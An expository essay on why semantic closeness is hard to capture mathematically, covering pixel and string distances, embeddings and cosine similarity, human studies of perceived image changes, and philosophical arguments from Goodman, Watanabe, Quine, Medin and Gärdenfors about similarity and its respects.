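# Why semantic closeness is hard to define mathematically, and why learned embeddings stand in for it

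## What do L1, L2 and Hamming distance measure, and why is it not meaning?

Semantic closeness is the degree to which two items mean or depict the same thing, whatever their surface form. Photographs of the same bridge in sunshine and in fog are semantically close, and so are a sentence and its translation. People can usually judge such pairs at a glance. Search engines, photo libraries and plagiarism checkers have to make the same judgement by computer, and nobody has written a formula for it. Engineers therefore train a model that turns each picture or text into a list of numbers, and they measure the distance between the lists.

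For much of the data that computers hold, the stored numbers are what people want to compare. Subtracting one bank balance from another gives the gap between them, and the distance between two points on a map is a definite number of metres. A photograph is also a list of numbers, but each one records the brightness of a single pixel, while a person may want to know whether two photographs show the same bridge. A text is a row of character codes, which have nothing to do with what the words mean. We can still subtract pixel values and character codes, but the result doesn't measure how similar two photographs are in subject or two texts are in meaning.

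### Distances on pixels and characters

Mathematicians call a distance function d a metric if it meets four conditions for all items x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, so no distance is negative.
- d(x, y) = 0 only when x and y are identical.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never shorter than the direct way.

The triangle inequality is useful for search. If x is near y and z is far from y, then z must also be far from x, so a program can skip z without computing the distance between x and z. But useful measures do not always obey the inequality. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), a survey of ways to score the closeness of words and concepts, notes that most definitions in that field ignore the axioms, and cites a measure for grouping data that performs well despite violating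 the triangle inequality.

To measure the distance between images, one first writes each image as a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, work through a small case. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 whole numbers between 0 and 255. In colour, each pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value, and the list grows to 2,352. For two such lists x and y of length n, the usual distances are:

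- L1 distance = |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|, the total amount of change.
- L2 distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²), the straight-line distance of school geometry.
- Hamming distance = the number of positions i at which xᵢ and yᵢ differ, by however much.

L1 and L2 are both p-norms. A p-norm distance is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute differences, each raised to the power p. As p grows, the largest difference matters more, and in the limit, called the L∞ distance, only that difference counts. Researchers who work with images often write Hamming distance as L0 and treat it as another p-norm.

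L1, L2 and Hamming distance can rank the same images differently, even before anyone compares them with human judgment. Suppose one copy of a greyscale picture has a single pixel changed by 100 steps of brightness, and another has 100 pixels changed by one step each. The L1 distance from the original is 100 for both copies. The L2 distance is 100 for the first copy and 10 for the second, so the second is closer. The Hamming distance is 1 for the first and 100 for the second, so the first is closer.

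There are limits to how far L1 and L2 can diverge. For any two vectors of length n,

L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √n · L2.

Asghar and colleagues give a short proof that L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √n · L2, where n is the number of values in each image. Squaring L1 gives L2² plus cross terms |xᵢ − yᵢ|·|xⱼ − yⱼ|, none of which is negative, so L2 ≤ L1, and images that are near in L1 are also near in L2. The upper bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of products of two lists is at most the product of their L2 lengths. Here the lists are the absolute differences and n ones, whose L2 length is √n. Neither bound can be improved, because L1 = L2 when two images differ in one pixel value, and L1 = √n · L2 when they differ by the same amount in every pixel value. For the 784-number picture √n is 28, and for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388.

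Hamming distance also works for text, with characters in place of pixels, but only for strings of equal length. Edit distance works for strings of any length. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. A program computes it by filling in a table whose entry D(i, j) is the edit distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j of the other. The table starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Each further entry is the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if character i of the first string matches character j of the second and 1 if it does not. The words "stone" and "tones" differ at all five positions, so their Hamming distance is 5. Their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the "s" at the front of "stone" and adding one at the end gives "tones".

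These four surface distances, computed directly on pixels, characters or bits, are all true metrics. They therefore differ from semantic closeness, because a metric allows distance zero only between identical items. Any metric on strings must put some distance between two differently worded sentences, even if they mean exactly the same thing.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the vector that a trained model assigns to an image or a text. If f stands for the model, f(x) is the embedding of item x, commonly a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The learned distance between two items is the distance between their embeddings:

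d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖,

where the double bars usually mean L2 length. Training adjusts f so that items which belong together receive nearby vectors.

Learned distance is never negative, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality, because L2 distance between vectors does. A metric must also give any two different items a distance greater than zero, but learned distance is zero whenever f maps two different items to the same vector. Learned distance is therefore a pseudometric in general, and a full metric only if f maps every item to a different vector.

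An image embedding has too few possible values to give every picture its own vector. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 1,204,224 bits to write down, so there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 such pictures. An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes only 24,576 bits, so some different pictures must share a vector. This doesn't show that any two photographs a person would take share one, because nearly all possible pictures are static. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction for text, between arbitrary input and actual language. Several parts of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, can give the same output for different inputs, so the network isn't guaranteed to be invertible on arbitrary input. The paper still considers these models invertible on actual language, in the practical sense that one can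 find a function that recovers the input from the output.

If two different sentences are perfect paraphrases, the distance between them should be zero. A pseudometric allows this, but no metric on strings does. A zero or near-zero distance is a problem when the two items differ in a way somebody cares about. The formula ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ doesn't rule this out, because whether it happens depends on f.

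Many systems compare embeddings by angle instead of by length of gap. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖),

and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Programmers often turn it into a "cosine distance" by taking 1 − cos(x, y). The name is misleading. Draw three arrows of length one on paper, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. From the first to the middle arrow the value is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and from the middle to the last it is 0.293 again. Straight from the first to the last it is 1 − 0 = 1. The detour costs 0.586 and the direct way costs 1, so the triangle inequality fails.

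*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows more generally that any measure that starts at zero and curves upward as the angle grows will break the triangle inequality for small angles. One minus the cosine curves upward because it grows roughly with the square of a small angle, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the value. The angle is a proper metric between directions, as 45 + 45 = 90 suggests. The square root of 1 − cos is also a metric for vectors of length one. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) derives this from the fact that the squared L2 distance between such vectors equals 2(1 − cos), which makes the square root the L2 distance divided by √2. In the example, the two short steps become 0.541 each and the direct distance stays at 1, so the inequality holds.

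The similarity score also has an inequality of its own. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the least similarity that x and y can have, given how similar each is to a third vector z. This lower bound is the cosine of the sum of the two angles. For the arrows at 45 degrees, it is the cosine of 90 degrees, which is 0 and exactly right. The defect in cosine distance therefore comes from how the angle is converted to a number, and it is easy to repair. Choosing between cosine and L2 does not settle whether small angles go with shared meaning.

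### Too far and too near

Surface distances put some items far apart that people regard as the same, and others close together that people regard as different. Take a row of eight pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1): 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifted by one place, it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A person sees the same fine stripes, but every pixel has flipped, so the L2 distance between the two rows is √8, or 2.83, the largest possible for eight such pixels. A uniform grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, differs from the original stripes by a half at each pixel, which gives an L2 distance of √(8 × 0.25) = 1.41. L2 therefore puts the grey row twice as close to the original stripes as the shifted stripes are. L1 gives the same order, with 8 for the shifted stripes and 4 for the grey. Hamming distance is 8 in both cases.

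A threshold predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether two items lie within a given distance, does not help. The shifted stripes are at the maximum L2 distance from the original stripes, so any threshold loose enough to accept them accepts every possible row of eight pixels.

L1, L2 and Hamming distance compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image, so they ignore which pixels are neighbours. Scrambling the pixels of two photographs in the same way leaves all three distances between them unchanged, even though both pictures now look like static.

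Real photographs behave like the stripes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows two pairs of images. People would say the images in one pair are more alike, but that pair has a much larger L2 distance because one of its images is a shifted version of the other. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two colour thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Each thumbnail consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible L2 distance is 55.43. In each one, at least 3,010 values had changed, and the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83.

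Surface distance can also be small between things that people consider different. In his lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Under Hamming distance, the closest pair was a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels, and under L1 it was a 7 and a 9. All of these pairs were closer together than a digit was to a noisy copy of itself. He added that noise spread over the whole image is a harsh test, and that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

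Sharif and colleagues made the same point in an experiment with people. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, gets them wrong. Researchers in that field usually define "slightly" by requiring the p-norm of the change to stay below a threshold. The 399 participants saw either unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool only a program, or pictures altered to fool people as well. Both altered sets had about the same surface distance from the originals. Participants chose the best of ten labels for each picture. For the digits, a team member redrew the numerals by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. The share of correct labels was as follows:

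| Distance from the original | Pictures | Unaltered | Altered to fool a program | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4 to 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | Colour thumbnails | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | Colour thumbnails | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing the same number of pixels can leave a digit perfectly legible or turn it into a different one. People who misread the redrawn digits were confident, at 4.19 on a five-point scale. Under L2, thumbnails at distance 6 misled people almost half the time, while the turned and shifted thumbnails of the dog and the horse still looked much the same at 15.83. Sharif and colleagues concede that a stricter threshold might make it impossible to fool people. It would also exclude even more of the harmless shifts.

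"The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" contradict each other, but they differ in only one of twenty characters. Their Hamming distance and edit distance are both 1, the smallest value two different strings can have. "The medicine no longer poses a danger" means nearly the same as the first sentence but is seventeen characters longer. Since each insertion adds only one character, its edit distance from the first sentence is at least 17. Hamming distance isn't defined for this pair because their lengths differ. Any edit-distance threshold high enough to include the paraphrase also includes the contradiction. Counting words instead of letters changes little, because the contradiction differs from the first sentence by one word, while the paraphrase shares only "The" with it.

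Edit distance depends only on which characters are the same as which others, but words get their meanings from convention, which is outside the string. If we encode both drug sentences with the same letter-substitution cipher, so that "a" always becomes "q", for example, the edit distance between them is still 1, even though no reader could tell what either sentence is about.

### Looking alike and meaning the same

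Perceptual similarity is the degree to which two images look alike to a person, and it can differ from semantic closeness. A husky and a wolf look alike but are different animals, while a penguin and a hummingbird are both birds but look very different. A photograph and a pencil sketch of the same chair depict one object with quite different arrays of pixels. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) treats visual and semantic similarity as separate quantities whose relationship must be investigated, and bases semantic similarity on the positions of two concepts in a hierarchy of kinds. Neither quantity has a universally accepted formula. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) define the "true perceptual distance" between two images as how different they appear to humans. This definition appeals to human judgment without giving a formula, and they approximate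 the distance with a neural network because nobody can readily compute it.

Most experiments that compare pixel distances with human judgement test perceptual similarity, usually just whether people can see a change at all. Pixel distances ought to do best on this kind of test, since they measure only change in pixels. A distance built to measure meaning could reasonably fail it. For example, if a parked car in a picture is changed from blue to red, everyone will notice, but the picture still shows the same car in the same street.

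### Pixel norms against human eyes

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, say that people are better at giving preferences than quantities. They therefore had participants pick the images that looked closest to a reference, rather than state each distance as a number. The images picked could differ from those closest to the reference in L1 distance.

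Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the whole family of p-norms without asking participants for numbers. They used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. A participant looked at one photograph and pressed an arrow key repeatedly, and each press altered the picture a little further in the same way. Participants were told to stop as soon as the picture looked different from the original. Each photograph was altered in ten ways. Eight changed a chosen set of values in equal steps, such as a single value, 288 scattered values, a small box in the middle, the area around the animal's eyes or the entire picture. The other two followed the patterns that common attack programs produce. The researchers recruited 68 people online and included four trials in which the picture suddenly turned noisy at the twentieth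 press. They kept the 42 people who reacted at the right moment in all four.

The p-norm distance at which people noticed a change to a photograph varied widely with the kind of change. If people noticed a change once some p-norm passed a threshold for that photograph, this distance would be the same for every kind of change. For the panda, the median L1 distance at which people noticed was 8,928 when the change affected 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581, about 120 times as large, when it followed one of the attack patterns. For the macaw, the median L2 distance was about 1,049 for an attack pattern and about 4,402 for a change to the whole picture. For the cat, the median L∞ distance was 35 for a small box and 12 for a large one.

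These comparisons rule out particular values of p, and Sen and colleagues used algebra to rule out the rest. If an alteration changes s values by the same amount a, its p-norm is a · s^(1/p). Two alterations with the same s therefore have equal norms only when their amounts are equal, whatever p is. If a p-norm matched what people notice, they would notice both alterations at the same a. On the cat picture, people noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values at a median of 62 steps, but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. A gap that size would be very unlikely by chance (p-value = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶). In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) gives the likely reason, which is that a p-norm gives every pixel the same weight, while people attend more to edges and to the parts of a picture that stand out.

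In the panda picture, people noticed a change to a large central box at a median of 6 steps, but noticed a change to the entire picture only at 9.5. Every p-norm implies the opposite, that people should notice a change at a smaller amount when it covers more of the picture. Perhaps the box was easier to notice because it had a sharp border against the black and white fur.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks. Twenty-seven of them, each cited more than a hundred times, measured their alterations with pixel p-norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification. The wide use of these norms is therefore not evidence that they match human perception.

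The study also cautioned against three replacements. Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a heap of brightness values and measures how much work it takes to reshape one heap into the other. Structural similarity is a hand-written formula that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The third was the L2 distance between deep features, the numbers in the final hidden layer of an image classifier called Inception V3. None of the three stayed constant across the just-noticeable pictures. The pixel 3-norm was the best approximation, judged by the spread of its values, but even that varied a good deal.

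For the macaw photograph, the median distance in deep features was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an attack pattern. But the researchers had computed the attack patterns against Inception V3, the same network that produced the features, so we would expect a large distance. The test shows that a learned distance can be very wrong about visibility when someone targets the network behind it, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary pictures. The test also used only three photographs, though one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all images.

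However, some evidence suggests that L2 distance tracks how people perceive changes to images. For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues had 18 people in a calibrated viewing room rate 360 altered pictures against their originals, from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". They then checked how well various formulas reproduced the order of the ratings. With 1 meaning perfect agreement in rank, L2 distance scored 0.958, Hamming distance 0.915 and L∞ only 0.645. The best of fifteen purpose-built formulas scored 0.973, while structural similarity scored 0.939, below L2. The paper concludes that p-norms are unsuitable, but its figures for L2 do not seem to support that conclusion.

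The two results are compatible because the studies altered their pictures in different ways. Fezza and colleagues took twelve photographs and applied six attack programs at five strengths each, from invisible to glaring. All the alterations were similar kinds of noise, and none shifted or rotated the image or put a box over the eyes. When the kind of change stays roughly fixed and only its strength varies, a larger L2 distance does mean more visible damage. Sen and colleagues varied the kind of change while holding visibility constant, and the norms were no longer a reliable measure of how visible a change was.

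Even when similar kinds of alterations have the same L∞ limit, some can be more visible than others. In a small study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. All four methods could change any pixel value by at most 16. Participants picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two.

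Laidlaw and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, collecting about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of images. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and said whether the two were the same. The alterations included noise, small spatial distortions, colour changes and compression artefacts, a much wider range than in the study by Fezza and colleagues. People called identical images different only 4.1% of the time, so guessing was rare. A learned distance based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. This correlation is between averages for each kind and strength of alteration, and agreement on single pairs may well be weaker. L2 distance on pixels did worse than both this learned distance and a distance computed from an untrained network with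 random weights.

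## Is there a single notion of similarity to write down?

Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether two pictures were the same, a question everyone could understand in the same way. Asking how similar two things are is much less clear, because a red bus is similar to a fire engine in colour and to a white bus in function. Philosophers and psychologists call each property that people compare, such as colour or function, a respect. A formula might capture similarity in general if it is something over and above all the respects, but otherwise there is no single thing for the formula to describe.

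The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought there was no single notion of similarity. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970, reprinted in a 1972 collection), he calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He objects to philosophers using it to explain, for example, how pictures depict things or why the past is a guide to the future. The seventh stricture, which underlies several of the others, is about measuring similarity by counting shared properties.

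The worry goes back at least to Plato. *Similarity* (2010), an essay on the blog Evolving Thoughts, quotes his *Protagoras*, where Protagoras says that anything resembles anything else in some way, even white and black, but that it isn't fair to call things alike because of one small point of resemblance. Goodman asks how anyone could tell which resemblances are small and which are large.

### Counting shared properties

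Goodman goes through the obvious definitions in turn. If sharing at least one property made two things similar, everything would be similar to everything, because any two things share some property. Requiring them to share all their properties would rule out every pair, since no two things do. A more promising definition compares pairs, so that a and b are more similar than c and d if a and b share more properties.

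To count properties, we have to know what a property is. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, so that "red" is the class of red things, and he lets every class count. Suppose the world contains only three photographs: a bridge in sunshine (S), the same bridge in fog (F) and a dog (D). They form seven classes, leaving out the empty one: {S}, {F}, {D}, {S, F}, {S, D}, {F, D} and {S, F, D}. Each pair of photographs divides the seven classes as follows:

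| Pair | Contain both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and F | {S, F}, {S, F, D} | {S}, {S, D} | {F}, {F, D} | {D} |
| S and D | {S, D}, {S, F, D} | {S}, {S, F} | {D}, {F, D} | {F} |
| F and D | {F, D}, {S, F, D} | {F}, {S, F} | {D}, {S, D} | {S} |

Every pair shares exactly two properties, so by this count the bridge in sunshine is as similar to the dog as to the bridge in fog.

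The same thing happens with any number n of objects. To build a class that contains both a and b, we choose whether to include each of the other n − 2 objects, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes. There are also 2^(n−2) classes with a but not b, and 2^(n−2) with b but not a. There are 2^(n−2) − 1 classes with neither, because we leave out the empty class. The total is 2^n − 1, and none of these numbers depends on which two objects we picked. Among ten photographs, every pair shares 256 of the 1,023 properties.

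We could also describe each photograph by a row of yes-or-no answers, one for each class, and take the Hamming distance between rows. This distance is a metric, but it is 2^(n−1) for every pair of different photographs, so no pair is closer than any other.

One might object that properties are more than classes, since having a heart and having kidneys could be different properties even if exactly the same animals had both. Goodman replies that such properties are notoriously hard to tell apart, and that nobody could seriously propose to measure similarity by counting them. One might also object that a class like {S, D} is just a list, while {S, F} corresponds to a real property, showing the bridge. This seems right, but S and D might be the two pictures taken in July. Someone sorting holiday photographs by date would want to keep {S, D} and drop {S, F}, and the count gives no reason to prefer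 either class.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the same result for predicates, descriptions that are true or false of each object. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The theorem starts from a finite number of basic predicates that are enough to tell the objects apart. It includes every predicate that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not", counts logically equivalent predicates as one, and gives each the same weight. Any two different objects then agree on exactly half of the predicates.

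The table compares two swans and a duckling using two basic predicates, "grey" and "on the left". Its third column is a compound predicate, which is true of a bird that is both grey and on the left, or is neither.

| Bird | Grey | On the left | Grey exactly if on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First swan | no | yes | no |
| Second swan | no | no | yes |
| Duckling | yes | no | no |

The first swan differs from the second swan on one of the two basic predicates and from the duckling on both, so it is closer to the second swan. When the third column is included, every pair of birds differs in exactly two columns. The two basic predicates yield sixteen predicates in all, including one that is always true and one that is always false, and every pair of birds agrees on eight of them.

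To prove this, we can choose a basic predicate P on which the two objects differ and pair each predicate Q with the predicate "Q or P, but not both". Because the objects differ on P, they agree on Q exactly when they disagree on its partner. They therefore agree on exactly one predicate in each pair, which is half of the total.

Counting only simple predicates would exclude the contrived-looking third column, but which predicates are simple depends on the vocabulary we start from. Suppose a language had one word for the third column and another for "on the left". Its speakers would have to define "grey" as "third column exactly if on the left", which is as roundabout as our definition of the third column.

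Goodman had used a similar trick in his work on prediction. He defined "grue" to describe things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence up to then fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one kind of relativity that comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

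### Weights, and who chooses them

To avoid these results, we have to count some properties for more than others. A simple similarity score would add up the weights of all the properties that two objects share:

s(a, b) = the sum of w(P) over every property P that a and b both have.

If all the weights are equal, every pair of objects gets the same score. But if the weights can differ, we can give each pair any non-negative score by putting that number on the class that contains just those two objects and zero on every larger class. Any table of non-negative similarity scores is therefore consistent with logic, and the reason for preferring one table must come from somewhere else. When engineers train a model to produce a distance, part of that reason comes from their choice of which pairs to treat as alike.

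Goodman considers weighting properties by their importance, but objects that importance depends on context and interests. His example is luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares more about their weight and the passengers about where they are going and whose they are. Suppose there are three suitcases. The first is red, weighs 12 kg and is going to Lisbon. The second is red, weighs 23 kg and is going to Oslo. The third is black, weighs 23 kg and is going to Lisbon. The first two are most alike in colour, the last two in weight, and the first and third in destination. The bystander, the pilot and the passengers could therefore each choose a different pair as the most similar without being mistaken.

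The weights can change quickly even for one person. In another of Goodman's examples, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one, so the first two look the most alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with vegetable dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are the most alike.

Goodman concludes that people can legitimately order even simple qualities by similarity in more than one way. For example, we can measure pitch with one number, its frequency. Middle C has a frequency of about 262 vibrations per second, the D next to it about 294 and the C an octave above it about 523, so middle C is much closer in frequency to the D. But the two Cs are the same note of the scale, and a melody moved up by an octave is still recognisably the same.

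In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists in the school of numerical taxonomy tried to classify organisms without any theory or considered choice of weights. They fed measurements into a computer and grouped the organisms by overall similarity. According to Evolving Thoughts, the groups depended on how researchers condensed the measurements into a few combined variables. Researchers also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong to the same group. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists used 90%, 95% or 99%. The same methods later became standard for comparing genetic sequences, where researchers know what they want to compare.

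### Naming the respect

Goodman compares similarity with motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until we say what the train is moving relative to. "These two things are similar" is also incomplete until we say in what respect, but once we do, he argues, the word "similar", unlike "moving", is redundant. To say that two suitcases are similar in both being red is just to say that both are red.

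He makes the same point about letters. A handwritten "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A", so we can't sort marks into letters by overall resemblance. All the marks that count as an "a" are similar in being an "a", but that doesn't help a program read handwriting.

Listing which pairs are similar doesn't remove the need to name the respect in which they are similar, because the list doesn't show whether the items have anything in common as a group. In his sixth stricture, Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Every two discs share a colour, but no colour is on all three. Three plain red discs would produce the same list of similar pairs, even though all three share a colour.

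The natural respect in which to compare two sentences is meaning. But Goodman had argued in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) that likeness of meaning is also a matter of degree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, he first supposed that two words mean the same if they apply to the same things. By that test "unicorn" and "centaur" mean the same, since both apply to nothing. So he required that longer phrases containing the words also apply to the same things, and "unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" do not. No two words pass this stricter test. Even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail it, because the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor description and not an unmarried-man description. Goodman accepted that no two expressions are exactly synonymous, and held that some pairs are closer in meaning because only uninteresting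 phrases separate them. But someone has to decide which phrases are interesting, which is the same problem as choosing weights.

The claim that "similar" becomes redundant is the weakest part of his case. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, point out that people usually compare things in several respects and combine the results into one judgement. We can know the respects without knowing how to combine them. Research on how people sort things into categories suggests that the effects of matches and mismatches multiply. If each mismatch halves the similarity, three mismatches leave an eighth of it. A rule that subtracted a fixed amount for each mismatch would give different answers from the same list of properties.

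People also call two things similar without knowing all the respects in which they are alike. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal, the quagga, is similar to a zebra will probably expect it to have hooves, though nobody mentioned hooves. Medin and colleagues offer this as an intuition, without data. If they are right, we can't always replace "similar" with a list of shared properties, because the word can lead people to guess at properties nobody has listed.

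### Innate standards of similarity

People often agree about similarity without discussing weights. The philosopher W. V. Quine explained this in *Natural Kinds* (1970) by saying that animals, including humans, are born with a standard of similarity. In his example, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that if all stimuli were equally alike, no creature could form a habit, since it would have no reason to repeat its response to one new stimulus rather than another.

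Quine thought that natural selection had probably shaped this standard, because creatures whose sense of similarity fits the regularities of nature make better predictions. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that a person's standard changes and "even turns multiple" with age, and that science eventually develops its own. Quine can therefore explain why people find the swans more like each other than like the duckling, even though logic doesn't favour that answer, but he doesn't write the standard down. Selection for finding food and avoiding predators also gives us little reason to expect an innate answer to questions such as which two legal contracts are most alike.

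Goodman can accept that nature matters. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, defends him on this point, arguing that facts about atoms, farms or the human mind may make a class relevant to someone. Goodman claims only that we can't say anything general beyond "relevant for this or that purpose". Hacking also asks whether, even within biology, natural classifications should follow form and function or evolutionary history.

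### How a comparison settles the respects

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible, but argue that it changes systematically. They say people work out in what respects two things are similar while comparing them, and each thing affects what people notice about the other. They write that Goodman called similarity a chameleon, but they prefer "two yoked chameleons" because the things being compared constrain each other.

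In their first experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One could be seen as having three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump on the right counted as a prong. Students saw it next to a drawing with either three clear prongs or four, and they tended to describe it as having the same number as its neighbour. Across 17 such sets, an average of 15.75 descriptions per set fitted the neighbouring drawing and only 4.86 fitted the alternative. When the drawings were unambiguous, students instead mostly mentioned features that set the two apart.

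The properties people think of for a word can depend on what they are comparing it with. When researchers informally asked people to list properties of candy bars, nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them. When people compared candy bars with popcorn, that was by far the most common answer. A list of properties written for each item in advance would probably have missed it.

In the third experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9. Sometimes they saw one pair at a time, and sometimes they saw three words together and rated two pairs:

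| Pair | Rated alone | Rated with the third word present |
|---|---|---|
| sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| black and white | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| black and red | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Students rated sunbeam closer to sunrise than sunset was when they saw the pairs separately, but the order reversed when they saw all three words. Medin and colleagues think that a pair of opposites seen alone draws attention to the one way they differ, and that a third word brings out what they share. Full reversals like this were rare, occurring in two of the eight sets built around opposites and two of thirty sets built around metaphors. More often, seeing another word changed the ratings but not their order. The researchers also say they had not expected the exact pattern for metaphors.

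These results count against the view that similarity is arbitrary, but they don't amount to a formula. Medin and colleagues say they have no single mathematical model for all of their findings. They also question how much agreement between people in similarity experiments shows, because experimenters may pick materials that vary only in ways that both they and their participants find natural. If so, similarity would look more stable in the laboratory than it is elsewhere.

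### Spaces with chosen dimensions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors offered a more mathematical reply in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He proposed that people represent things in several spaces, such as those for colour, time, taste and shape, each with its own dimensions and distance. The context determines which spaces are used and stretches or shrinks their axes. A suitcase would have one position in a colour space and another on a scale of weight, and the pilot would give nearly all the emphasis to weight.

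This also limits what counts as a property. Gärdenfors identifies natural properties with convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Such regions can be formed by assigning every point to the nearest typical example, such as a typical red or a typical orange. "Grue" isn't a region of colour space, because whether it applies to a colour depends on a date.

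Requiring classes to be convex is enough to make Goodman's count of shared classes differ between pairs of objects. Suppose three objects lie on a line at positions 1, 2 and 9, and we admit only the classes that an interval can pick out. This excludes the class containing just the objects at 1 and 9, because any interval that covers both also covers the one at 2. The objects at 1 and 2 still share two classes, as do those at 2 and 9, but the objects at 1 and 9 now share only one. The count is still the same for the first two pairs, even though 2 is closer to 1 than to 9, so we also need the distance along the line.

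Gärdenfors's theory gives an exact definition of similarity once we know the dimensions and how much each one matters. Psychologists have a good idea of the dimensions of colour, but nobody has a comparable list for everything a photograph can show or a sentence can mean.

### What Goodman's argument leaves possible

Goodman and Watanabe showed that every measure of similarity requires a weighting of properties, but a measure can still be good for a stated purpose. The pilot can use the difference in weight between two suitcases, which is exact and easy to compute. It is only a pseudometric, because it is zero for two different bags of equal weight, but the pilot doesn't need to tell those bags apart.

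Even a clearly stated purpose doesn't always give us a formula. "Do these photographs show the same bridge?" is a clear question, and people who know the bridge will nearly always agree on the answer. The month and the colour of the sky are irrelevant. But we still don't know how to write down a rule that computes the answer from the pixels. Goodman's argument explains why one formula can't serve every purpose, but not why a formula for this purpose is so hard to find.

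A measure could also aim to predict what people say. Hahn and colleagues (2003) think the best answer to the charge that similarity is too vague is to build explicit measures and see whether they account for the evidence. According to the abstract of *The role of similarity in categorization*, the objections have merit, but similarity can be constrained enough to explain many categories at least in part.

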